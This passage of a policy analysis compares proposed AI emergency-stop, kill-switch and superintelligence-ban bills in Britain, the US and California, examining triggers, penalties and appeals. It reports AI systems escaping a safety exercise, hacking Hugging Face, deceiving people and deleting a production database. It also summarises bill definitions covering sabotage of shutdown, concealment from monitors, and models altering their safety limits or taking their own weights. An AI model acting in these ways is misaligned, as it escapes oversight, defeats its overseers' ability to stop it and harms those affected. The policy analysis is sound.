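Jules Robins, the only person who took up Mowshowitz's public request to read the bill, was pleased with it. Robins said it would be a "huge win" if Congress treated the text as a starting point, though it would need a lot more work. In contrast to Chilson, Robins would have preferred fewer checks on officials, reasoning that the bill would only work with committed officials in charge anyway.

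Robins conceded that the text left room for overreach and that better safeguards probably existed. But nobody knows yet what keeping very advanced AI safe will require, and Robins doubted that any law could adapt to that uncertainty without granting powers broad enough to abuse.

Chilson and Robins agree that the bill's results would depend heavily on who held office. Chilson concluded that nobody should have the powers, and Robins that the right people should have fewer obstacles. The disagreement reassured Mowshowitz, who wrote that the right proposal should raise concerns in both directions. This is too generous, because a bill can have real flaws in both directions. CAIP's trigger for the President looks too loose, and its penalty for never applying for a permit looks too light.

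The Anthropic disputes are a reason not to remove checks. Robins had worried about officials who would not act, but the officials in Lin's ruling acted at once, for a reason that had little to do with safety. Fewer checks would have helped them as much as they would help an official sincerely trying to prevent a catastrophe. Removing checks also wouldn't make a timid Administrator act. The bill's routine duty to stop training at a benchmark score works better for that problem, because it takes effect without anyone's decision. To make inaction harder in emergencies without making a wrongful halt easier, Congress could require the Administrator to answer a written warning from the agency's own scientists within a day or two, with reasons.

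In his 2025 post, Green-Lowe answered people who wanted something stronger. He accepted that a global moratorium on superintelligence research would probably protect people better than mandatory audits, if governments could agree on one and enforce it, but he saw no way for CAIP to help bring that about. He wrote that CAIP's proposals were already as intense as the group could make them while still getting Congress to listen.

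## What have groups seeking a ban on superintelligence drafted?

ControlAI has drafted a British bill that would make building superintelligence a crime punishable by up to life in prison. The bill would also let the Home Secretary halt work on a dangerous AI system for up to six months at a time. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced legislation that would permanently ban superintelligence and immediately pause advanced AI. They do not credit an advocacy group with writing it.

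Under the emergency power in CAIP's bill, a developer who has followed the permit rules can lawfully keep training until someone orders a halt, even if the Administrator is just too timid to act. A ban makes the forbidden work illegal from the first day, even if nobody in government has noticed it.

A ban has to define the forbidden work in advance, even though nobody has built the systems it covers, because developers need to know before they start whether their work is legal. An official with an emergency power can instead decide how to respond to a single strange test result. Prosecutors act after a ban has been broken, so someone still needs the authority to stop a dangerous system in the meantime. ControlAI's draft therefore contains both a ban and powers to order a stop.

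### Two ways to define superintelligence

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as any AI system that could seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can neutralise, evade or otherwise defeat the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Under this definition, a system that outperformed every living mathematician would be legal if it could not do this, while a less versatile system that was superb at hacking might be illegal.

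The American bill defines the systems it covers by comparing their performance with that of humans. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, released on 3 September 2026, covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill they introduced on 23 September covers systems that outperform humans in most domains or tasks.

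Dropping the word "match" changes what the ban would cover. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reported that OpenAI released its Astra model on the day the summary came out, and that the company's president said it might qualify as artificial general intelligence. That term usually means AI roughly equal to humans, so the first wording might have outlawed Astra. The later wording still does not specify whether a system must beat an average adult or the best expert in each field.

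Both versions of the American bill also cover a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This resembles ControlAI's definition, but a system could defeat one country's police and army without being able to disempower all of humanity.

### What ControlAI's bill would make illegal

ControlAI wrote the *UK ASI Draft Bill* with support from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. The draft describes a domestic ban as a first step toward an international agreement. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the bill in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. The provisions described here come from ControlAI's draft, and the version before Parliament may differ in detail.

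The main offences are developing superintelligence, intentionally or recklessly, and intentionally deploying or operating it. By the time anyone could prove that a system met the definition, however, it might be too late to prosecute. The bill therefore also regulates three kinds of "precursor":

- Resources: measurable inputs, above all computing power. Designated suppliers would have to keep a register of their customers, and any supplier would have to report a suspected offence.
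- Skills: hacking, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as weapons. A skill counts only if the system can use it without meaningful human direction.
- Accelerants: research goals that would make superintelligence much more likely. The bill names one, which is AI that carries out AI research with "material autonomy".

Pursuing an accelerant would carry the same maximum sentence as building superintelligence. A company could still use AI in its research if a person approved the objectives and methods before each major stage. It could not set out to build agents that choose and run the next experiment themselves.

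The rules on skills are the broadest. Under section 7, work designed to materially improve a precursor skill counts as helping to develop superintelligence. If the improvement was accidental, a court would presume that the work had carried a substantial risk, though prosecutors would still have to show that the developer had handled the risk unreasonably. Programming and hacking draw on much of the same knowledge, so training a model to program better will often make it better at hacking too. ControlAI anticipated such spillovers, and its bill would require the Home Secretary to prescribe precautions against them, including filtering the training data. Few companies could train a general-purpose frontier model in Britain under these rules without risking prosecution, even if the model was far from superintelligent.

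A laboratory that honestly reported a surprising result might therefore be confessing to a crime that carries life in prison. The bill gives the Home Secretary six months to set up a self-reporting scheme that would protect developers who had taken the prescribed measures.

A company could be fined up to £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. After a conviction for the main offences, the court would have to confiscate the model weights, data and hardware involved and order their destruction, unless investigators needed them. Requiring a conviction first protects against destroying property by mistake much better than CAIP's bill seems to have done. But such a complex criminal case could take years, and the authorities would need another power to keep the system switched off until the case ended.

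### The Home Secretary's power to order a stop

The bill has two such powers, and the Home Secretary would hold both.

| | Suspension notice (section 26) | Emergency direction (section 29) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Reasonable belief in a past, present or likely breach, and a material risk of contributing to superintelligence | Reasonable belief that a precursor skill has reached, or is approaching, a level that poses a material risk to national security |
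| Can it apply to a developer who has obeyed the law? | Only if a breach is likely | Yes |
| Maximum length | None | Six months, renewable |
| Reasons required | The grounds | The grounds, with the evidence or assessment behind them |
| Appeal | No special route | No special route |
| Maximum prison term for defiance | Two years | Two years |

The emergency direction is the closest equivalent to CAIP's halt order. It could require a developer to stop or change an activity, stop using particular equipment, or take any other step the Home Secretary considers necessary and proportionate. The danger would not have to be imminent, but the Home Secretary would have to consider its imminence and severity, the effect on lawful work, and whether a milder measure would be enough.

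If the hypothetical developer's model jumped from 22 to 74 percent on a biology benchmark, the Home Secretary could issue a direction before the score reached 80 percent or anyone planned a release. But the Home Secretary would have to explain in the direction why a test of knowledge showed that the model was close to designing a weapon without human guidance. A second test in which the model planned the work itself would be much better evidence. CAIP's bill, by contrast, does not appear to require written reasons.

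The time limit on directions is weak because the bill does not cap the number of renewals or require Parliament to vote on them. The Home Secretary would only have to review the direction and give Parliament a statement of reasons. CAIP's stop, by contrast, would have needed an act of Congress to continue after about a year. The Home Secretary could avoid even these renewal conditions by issuing a suspension notice, which could last for any period specified in it. Issuing one would require a belief that a breach had happened or was likely, but this would seldom be hard to argue because so much ordinary frontier work might breach the bill.

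A halted company could ask the High Court for judicial review, and judges can suspend a minister's decision while they consider a case. The phrase "reasonably believes" would help the company more than CAIP's "deems necessary". In *Liversidge v Anderson* (1941), the House of Lords let a wartime Home Secretary detain a man without showing reasonable grounds, but later judges rejected that decision. A modern court would expect to see grounds, though it would probably defer to the government on how serious a security risk was. A company that won might still lose money, because the bill gives it no right to compensation.

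The emergency direction has practical gaps. A skill counts as a precursor only once the Home Secretary has listed it in regulations. The bill requires regulations on the four named skills but sets no deadline, so a Home Secretary who never made them would have no emergency power. A direction can go only to the person who developed or operates the system. If that person refused to comply or had lost control, the Home Secretary could not use section 29 to order an uninvolved data centre owner to cut the power.

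ControlAI and Sobel have proposed a separate measure that would fill this last gap. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* would change the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to let a minister order data centres to shut down during an AI emergency, as a last resort. More than ten MPs from several parties support it. The amendment defines superintelligence differently, as AI that can autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight and upend international stability. If Parliament passed both texts unchanged, British law would have two definitions of superintelligence.

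The maximum sentence for defying an emergency direction is two years in prison, much lower than the 10 to 25 years in CAIP's bill. But a developer who carried on might also be committing the main offence, and could face life in prison.

The bill would not criminalise work carried out wholly abroad. A laboratory that trains and manages its models in California would be unaffected, even if its products were popular in Britain. But the bill treats an activity as British if a substantial part of its technical or organisational steps takes place in Britain. It could therefore apply to Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, if managers there directed a training run on chips in the United States.

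### Why the British bill is unlikely to pass

Sobel introduced the text as a private member's bill, a bill from an MP who is not a minister. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains that such bills rarely become law because they lack parliamentary time and government support. The government controls most of the Commons timetable. Private members' bills normally get 13 Fridays in a session, and MPs who do well in a ballot go first. Opponents can keep talking until the time runs out, and supporters need 100 MPs to force a vote on a Friday, when most prefer to be in their constituencies. The Abortion Act 1967 began as a private member's bill and passed partly because the government gave it extra time.

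Sobel's bill will not get that help from the present government, which decided that a ban was not the "right approach", according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). The government was still exploring narrower measures against national security risks. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers then asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back the bill, without success. According to Sobel, over 125 parliamentarians support ControlAI's less specific call for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. Sobel also wants AI safety on the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027.

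MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) points out that lawmakers often introduce bills of this kind to draw attention to an issue. This one could also be useful to a government that wanted a narrower measure. It could adopt the emergency direction in section 29 without the criminal offences, because the direction depends on the definitions of precursor skills but not on the ban itself.

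### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In addition to its permanent ban, the Sanders and Casar bill would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. GPT-4 was already above that threshold, so the pause would cover every serious attempt to build a better frontier model. It would stop far more work on the first day than any emergency order aimed at a single company. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

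This is a general moratorium with no fixed end date. Unlike CAIP's emergency stop, it would last until the government finished setting up a department. A President who opposed AI could prolong it by leaving posts empty, while one who favoured the industry would have a reason to hurry and might fill the department with people who would write weak rules.

Even a willing government might need years to get a new agency running. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but the bureau didn't open until a year later and had no Senate-confirmed director until July 2013. On a similar schedule, the pause could easily last two or three years.

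After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would need to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a model to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle. It would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence and the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert shutdown commands.

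Casar also highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. Read literally, the ban could outlaw models already in use, since some have deceived people. Stan describes self-modification more mildly, as a warning sign the department would watch for. That reading fits better with the department's task of supervising the removal of dangerous capabilities, because a developer could then correct a model instead of having to withdraw it.

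The sponsors' summary does not list a separate power to halt one company at short notice. The pause would serve that purpose at first, and later the department could refuse a charter or an approval. The difficult case is an approved system that later becomes dangerous without being superintelligent. Officials could supervise the removal of the dangerous ability, but current techniques often suppress an ability rather than erase it, and further training can bring it back. The department would need clear authority to keep the system offline in the meantime, and CAIP's emergency section comes closer to providing that authority than anything in the summary.

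Individuals who violated the ban or the pause could face up to 20 years in prison. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as legal action forcing a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. Shareholders would have reason to fear this penalty. But dissolving a company does not dispose of its models, so the government would still have to secure or destroy the weights before a liquidator could sell them.

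### Who supported the American bill

Neither the sponsors' summary nor the announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, names an outside drafter. ControlAI has said it is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans, and the American bill and the British draft both use the word "precursor" for some of the same abilities. This is not enough evidence that ControlAI helped draft the American bill, whose main definition and new department have no counterpart in the British draft.

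The endorsements are easier to establish. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) reports that several current employees of AI companies signed a statement of support, including an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer who said he was not speaking for his employer. The environmental group Food & Water Watch is collecting signatures through its petition *Congress*, which lists the bills as H.R. 10538 and S. 5493.

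The Alliance for Secure AI, which also campaigns on AI risk, declined to endorse the ban. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". He had earlier called for an enforceable and verifiable deal between President Trump and China's President Xi Jinping.

ABC News judged the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. It will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

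### Objections and replies

Some in the technology industry object to a mandatory pause in the United States without an international agreement. Casar replied that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument against self-regulation, but it leaves open what would happen if Chinese developers kept going. To address this, the bill calls for seeking international agreements and using tools such as export controls, and Sanders urged Trump to negotiate limits with Xi. None of these efforts has to succeed before the pause begins, so the objection still fully applies to a pause that could last for years.

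Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", a day before the sponsors unveiled their text. If he is right, a permanent ban would give up the chance to win. Sanders thinks nobody would control such a system, in which case building it first would bring no advantage.

Critics also say that nobody can define superintelligence precisely enough to ban it. According to Resistbot's online petition *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy replies that laws often regulate categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation, and that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late to act. Both points support giving a regulator discretion, but they are less convincing for a crime that carries 20 years in prison. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a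 sentencing law because it was too vague to give people fair notice. ControlAI's offences have a similar weakness, since a developer would have to predict whether a system could defeat the police or the army. The pause is safer from a vagueness challenge because it depends on a number that a developer can calculate before training.

Other critics regard talk of an AI apocalypse as advertising for the industry and want lawmakers to deal with the technology's effects on ordinary people instead. Sanders and Casar respond by citing recent incidents. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents in a safety exercise got onto the internet, coordinated with one another and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sanders' office also points out that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic each promised to pause development if it outran their safeguards, and accuses them of doing nothing meaningful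 to keep that promise.

The incident shows that some of the danger is real, but not whether a ban or an emergency power would deal with it better. According to Sanders' office, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. No official could have ordered a halt during that time, because nobody who could have asked for one knew about the problem. A ban would have made the conduct illegal but would not have revealed it any sooner. Closer monitoring might have revealed it sooner, and both bills provide for that, ControlAI's through inspections and the American one through the new department.

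## Which advocacy-backed bills require a shutdown switch?

Two bills backed by AI safety groups would require developers to keep a working way to shut down their own models. They are California's SB 1047, which was vetoed in 2024, and the AI Kill Switch Act of July 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, but only after an incident.

A halt order achieves little if the company can't carry it out. Many copies of a popular model run at once on thousands of chips, some in data centres owned by cloud companies that resell access. To stop the model, staff need to know where every copy is running and have credentials that work at each site.

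They may also need a way to stop only part of the service. The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models barred only foreign nationals. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, Anthropic said it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it suspended access for everyone worldwide.

*The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Axios, 2026) reports that developers are already building emergency shutdown mechanisms, but researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. A law can require companies to build a shutdown switch before anyone needs it, but it can't settle whether the switch would stop such a system.

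### SB 1047's "full shutdown"

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In California, a bill's sponsors are the outside groups that propose it and campaign for it. SB 1047's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security Project Action and the youth group Encode Justice.

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* would have required a developer to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before starting to train a covered model. In the final version, a covered model was generally one trained with more than 10^26 operations and at a cost of over $100 million. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary, a full shutdown meant stopping the training, the model itself and any derivatives under the developer's control. The duty therefore did not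 cover copies of an open-weight model that other people had downloaded.

The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1047* describes a second switch, held by companies that rent out large computing clusters. These companies would have needed the ability to cut off a customer training an advanced model, which would have helped if the developer refused to act or had lost control.

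The state's Attorney General would have had to ask a court for an injunction to force a shutdown, since no official could have ordered it directly. The developer would also have had to publish the conditions under which it would shut a model down, according to the law firm Pillsbury. It could have been fined up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or up to 30 percent for a later violation. After amendments in August 2024, those fines applied only if a violation had caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, though a developer with a broken switch could still have faced an injunction without either.

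The California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024) would have made cloud companies install a kill switch, as Chilson claimed in Reason. He was wrong that it would also have given the governor "additional emergency authorities". California governors can already proclaim emergencies under the state's Emergency Services Act, and the bill would have given them advice on using that power. In the April 2024 version, developers would have reported safety incidents to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. The division would have issued guidance on which AI events might amount to a state of emergency and what the governor could then order, and an advisory committee would have told the governor when to consider proclaiming one. Chilson probably had these provisions in mind.

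Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His main objection was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security if smaller ones proved just as dangerous (Office of the Governor of California, 2024). He did not specifically criticize the shutdown duty.

A year later, Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports. The summary in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) lists no requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. On 7 December 2026, California lawmakers took up shutdown again, introducing a package that would ensure emergency shutdown plans for unsafe AI and temporarily ban work on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

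### How the AI Kill Switch Act would work

Reps. Ted Lieu (D-CA) and Nathaniel Moran (R-TX) introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face. ControlAI, the Future of Life Institute, the Alliance for Secure AI, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the AI Policy Network endorsed the bill (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The AI Policy Network's president, Mark Beall, co-wrote the Gladstone plan. Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who later declined to endorse the Sanders and Casar ban, supported this bill without reservation. ControlAI's Connor Leahy called it "a great step in the right direction" but said more work was needed on the risk of extinction from superintelligence.

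The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers companies that operate a qualifying AI system, offer it through an online service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A system qualifies if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current American cloud prices. If a chip rents for $2 an hour and performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 operations, more than three times the estimate for GPT-4. The same amount will buy more operations as computing gets cheaper, but the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions every year.

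Within 90 days of enactment, the Secretary would also have to issue a rule on shutdown capability. The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is part of the department. The rule would require every covered company to be able to:

- stop inference, which means running a trained model to produce output;
- end users' access;
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that the company or the Secretary has identified as risky;
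- shut the system down.

The sponsors' announcement also lists throttling, or slowing a system down. Under the bill, the Secretary only has to consider requiring it, along with other partial measures such as disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. The Secretary could leave all of these out of the rule. A company might then receive an order to slow a model down without ever having built the means to do it.

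A "covered incident" is any of four events, provided that it happens outside structured testing:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment, by the system, of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
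- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by altering its safety restrictions or getting access to its own weights.

Only the second of these events requires any harm, and loss of control could be minor. *AI is already too powerful* (Lieu, 2026) describes an AI agent that deleted a software company's entire production database in April while trying to fix a mismatch in login credentials. If a covered model did that, the Secretary could plausibly call it a covered incident. The main protection against overreaction is that any order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident.

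Suppose a company discovers on 1 June 2027 that its model has been hiding actions from a monitor:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| By 16 June | The company reports the incident to the Secretary |
| 18 June | The Secretary consults the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, then orders the model offline |
| By 20 June | The company may ask the Secretary to reconsider, but must obey in the meantime |
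| By 25 June | The Secretary decides; silence counts as a refusal |
| By 17 August | The company may ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order |

The Secretary could act sooner after learning of the incident some other way. But if the company's report is the first warning, 15 days is a long time to wait, because the emergency might be over in a week or two.

A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the technical record of what the system did), warn users where practicable, and confirm to the Secretary that it has complied. Officials would then verify compliance through an audit, an on-site inspection or other forensic review. Preserving the weights is much more sensible than the destruction Chilson described in CAIP's bill, because it keeps the evidence for investigators. The Secretary must also report each order to Congress,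 though this bill sets no deadline.

The appeal would give the company an answer within a week, which is faster than anything CAIP's bill appears to have offered. But the answer would come from the official who issued the order, and the company would have only 48 hours to write its petition. The appeals court, which took 206 days to decide Anthropic's case, could take much longer.

Fines could reach $2 million a day for breaking the rules, such as by having no working switch, and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The Secretary could impose either fine only after giving notice and a chance for a hearing. The bill has no prison terms. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, $20 million is more than 14 days' revenue. For one with $36.5 billion, it is about five hours' revenue, and the company might think it could afford to ignore the order for a week. The Attorney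 General could then ask a judge to enforce the order, and a company would be much less willing to defy a court.

One clause could undermine the duty to keep a switch. Under it, a failure caused by a "technical defect" is not a violation if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, the clause would give a company whose switch failed on the day of the order a month to repair it without penalty. The bill also does not require companies to test their switches, although the Secretary could add a testing requirement to the rule. Regular drills would probably do more than larger fines, because companies that practised shutdowns would find defects before an emergency.

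### What an order under the Act could not do

The Act's most serious flaw, and the easiest to correct, is that it sets no maximum length for an order. It also does not require the Secretary to specify what the company must fix, or to lift the order once the danger has passed. A company that repaired its model in the fourth month would have missed both the 48-hour window and the 60-day deadline for going to court. It could ask the Secretary to lift the order and, if refused, try a new lawsuit. CAIP's bill, though loosely worded, made a stop lapse unless somebody renewed it.

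The Secretary also cannot order anything until a covered incident has happened. That may rule out an order when a model proves able to design a pathogen, or when a terrorist group is caught trying to use it to design one. The FRONTIER Act, introduced on the same day, would allow time-limited orders against imminent risks.

Requiring an incident first makes the power harder to abuse, because the Secretary must identify an event and a court can check whether it took place. But waiting is a serious drawback when the danger could kill thousands of people at once. It is less of a problem for the other incidents on the list, such as a model that resists shutdown, because they may come before serious harm.

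The halt powers mostly don't cover training either, because the capabilities a company must maintain all concern a finished system that people are using. A lawyer could argue that an order "may include" other steps, but a model still in its first training run may not yet have used $100 million of computing power, and its misbehaviour would usually be found during exempt tests. SB 1047 was stronger here because its definition of a full shutdown included training.

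The Act would not cover a company that sells nothing to outsiders, however powerful its models. In the summer of 2026, Safe Superintelligence was one such company, a start-up trying to build superintelligence before releasing any product. The Act would probably also not cover a developer that only published its weights for others to run. The Secretary might try to close these gaps when updating the definitions, but a court could object that Congress wrote the revenue test deliberately.

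The Act is less clear about models that a covered company builds and keeps for internal use. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reads the Act as applying only to systems that a company offers to others. But the Act defines a covered system only by its cost, so an unreleased OpenAI model could qualify because OpenAI sells other models. Congress could resolve this by adding one sentence to the Act.

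This Act would not affect the hypothetical developer whose model jumped to 74 percent on a biology benchmark. The training run of 6 × 10^24 operations would cost about $8 million at the same prices, the model has no outside users, and no incident has occurred.

The exemption for testing has attracted the most ridicule, because the OpenAI breach began in an internal evaluation. The government could argue that the exemption ended when the models escaped, since the Act defines red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) as taking place in a "controlled environment". But the Act also exempts "other structured testing", which it does not define. The sponsors' other example is Fable, which the Commerce Department restricted after Amazon researchers found a way around its safeguards, according to Roll Call. That was a weakness somebody might exploit later, so it would not by itself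 be a covered incident. The sponsors nevertheless promised in their announcement that the bill "addresses the problems caused by these two recent incidents".

### Objections to the switch

The CyberScoop opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* argues that a mandatory switch is a deliberate security weakness. It compares the switch to the Clipper Chip, which the National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt communications while guaranteeing the government a way in. Researchers found a serious flaw in the chip a year later. The article concedes that the comparison is limited, because the chip threatened the secrecy of messages while a kill switch threatens the availability of a service. It warns that attackers could exploit the switch to disable AI systems in banks, power grids and water supplies.

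The comparison is weaker than the article allows. The Clipper Chip would have given the government its own access, whereas under the Act the company keeps the switch and the government sends it an order. Companies that host their own models can already turn them off. But an attacker or an angry employee could do great damage with one command that shuts everything down, so the Secretary's rule should require at least two people to approve its use. The article's alternatives, including mandatory red-teaming and clearer liability, would reduce the number of emergencies but not stop one in progress.

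The *Washington Examiner*'s *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with an AI that attacks air traffic control and changes the passwords on its own servers to lock out its operators, and dismisses such scenarios as science fiction. If such an attack did happen, a switch that depended on those passwords would be useless, which is a good reason to put the switch on separate equipment rather than go without one.

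Other objections concern the people who depend on these models. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) points out that businesses could lose an important tool overnight and would need a second model in reserve. Foreign governments might avoid American AI for fear that Washington could turn it off. Because of that fear, Secretary of State Marco Rubio had already asked American diplomats to push back against talk of a "kill switch", according to a Reuters report cited in Politico. The June export controls had shown that Washington could already cut off foreign users without this law, so a statute with a defined trigger might reassure them slightly, though not much if it had no end date.

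The industry's main practical objection will probably be cost. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, Nikki Bhargava of the law firm Reed Smith expected some opposition because a shutdown capability is "costly and burdensome" to build and existing systems may lack it, but she hesitated to call the opposition significant given the bipartisan interest. Some companies already ask for similar controls in their contracts with AI suppliers.

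Some conservatives see the bill as an attack on liberty. The Secretary must determine that a covered incident has occurred before ordering a shutdown, so the headline of *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* (Charles, 2026) exaggerates in warning that the government could shut down AI "on a whim". Civil libertarians have a better argument against the requirement that companies be able to suspend any user whom the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of breaking the law or even the company's terms of service. The Secretary could order such suspensions only after a covered incident, but a minor loss of control might be enough. The bill does not require a warrant or let suspended users appeal. Given the administration's treatment of Anthropic, Congress would be wise to limit this power to accounts connected with the incident.

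In August 2026, Lieu responded to critics of the bill who thought existing powers were enough. He called the June export controls a "blunt trade instrument" with nothing between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure," he wrote. He described his bill as graduated by design, with a shutdown as the last resort. The bill's proportionality requirement supports that description, but moving the partial measures into the mandatory list would have made it fully true.

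Lieu also compared the switch to recalls of contaminated food, dangerous toys and defective cars. The Food and Drug Administration can order a food recall before anyone falls ill, if serious harm is reasonably probable, and must offer the company a hearing within two days of the order. Lieu's bill is weaker because it provides for neither shutdown orders before harm occurs nor a hearing within two days.

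He cited a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring companies to maintain a shutdown capability. That is strong support, but a voter could want every company to have a switch without wanting the Secretary of Homeland Security to decide when to use it. Congress could require the switch without giving the Secretary that power. The requirement would still be useful, because a company could use its switch in an emergency that no official had heard of.

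### Prospects in Congress

The bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu had wanted Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, between the November election and the start of the new Congress. If it doesn't pass by then, he will have to reintroduce it.

Lieu will be better placed to promote the bill then, because House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post, on 18 November, and their party will control the House from January. Saxena (2026) reports in *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch* that on 1 December Lieu said he expected more AI hearings and votes under Democratic control, and that he would release a broader bill on AI safety, testing and disclosure before the end of the year. Lieu wants Congress to set broad standards and leave the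 details to agencies, because requirements written into law may need revision as the technology changes.

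## How does the FRONTIER Act's emergency order compare with the advocates' drafts?

The FRONTIER Act came from two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA), rather than an advocacy group. Its emergency order has several protections that CAIP's 2024 bill appears to lack, including written reasons and a hearing with a deadline. But the Secretary of Commerce could renew an order every 90 days without asking Congress, and a halted company could bring hardly any challenge in court for up to 45 days.

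LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists four more sponsors, two from each party. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* traces the text to the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that appeared seven weeks earlier. Nothing in that history suggests that CAIP's bill was a source. The FRONTIER Act and CAIP's bill share some features, but anyone writing an emergency power has to choose an official, a trigger and a time limit.

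### What counts as an imminent catastrophic risk

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary suspend or restrict a company's development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. The Act sets no minimum revenue for the company, so unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, it could apply to a start-up with no products.

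A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

- gives help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or acts in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
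- evades the control of its developer or user.

None of the passages Mowshowitz quotes from CAIP's bill sets such a scale of harm. An official could hardly describe a contract dispute, like the Pentagon's with Anthropic, as a threat to 50 lives.

The definition comes almost word for word from California's SB 53, a transparency law, and it suits an emergency power less well. SB 53's numerical thresholds help determine which dangers a company must discuss in its published safety framework, so if they are slightly wrong, the company writes about the wrong things. In an emergency law, the same thresholds determine whether officials can act at all. A model that attacked ten companies separately, doing $200 million of damage to each, might never cause a single incident large enough to count. *Congress moves at tech pace* criticises the bill on similar grounds, because the government would see a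 great deal but could act only on large events. However, the Secretary does not have to wait for a large event, since a smaller attack could be good evidence that a much worse one is possible.

The word "imminent" restricts the FRONTIER Act's emergency order surprisingly little. The Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", so the risk has to be close even if the harm is distant. CAIP left "imminent" undefined, which allowed that reading, and the FRONTIER Act practically adopts it.

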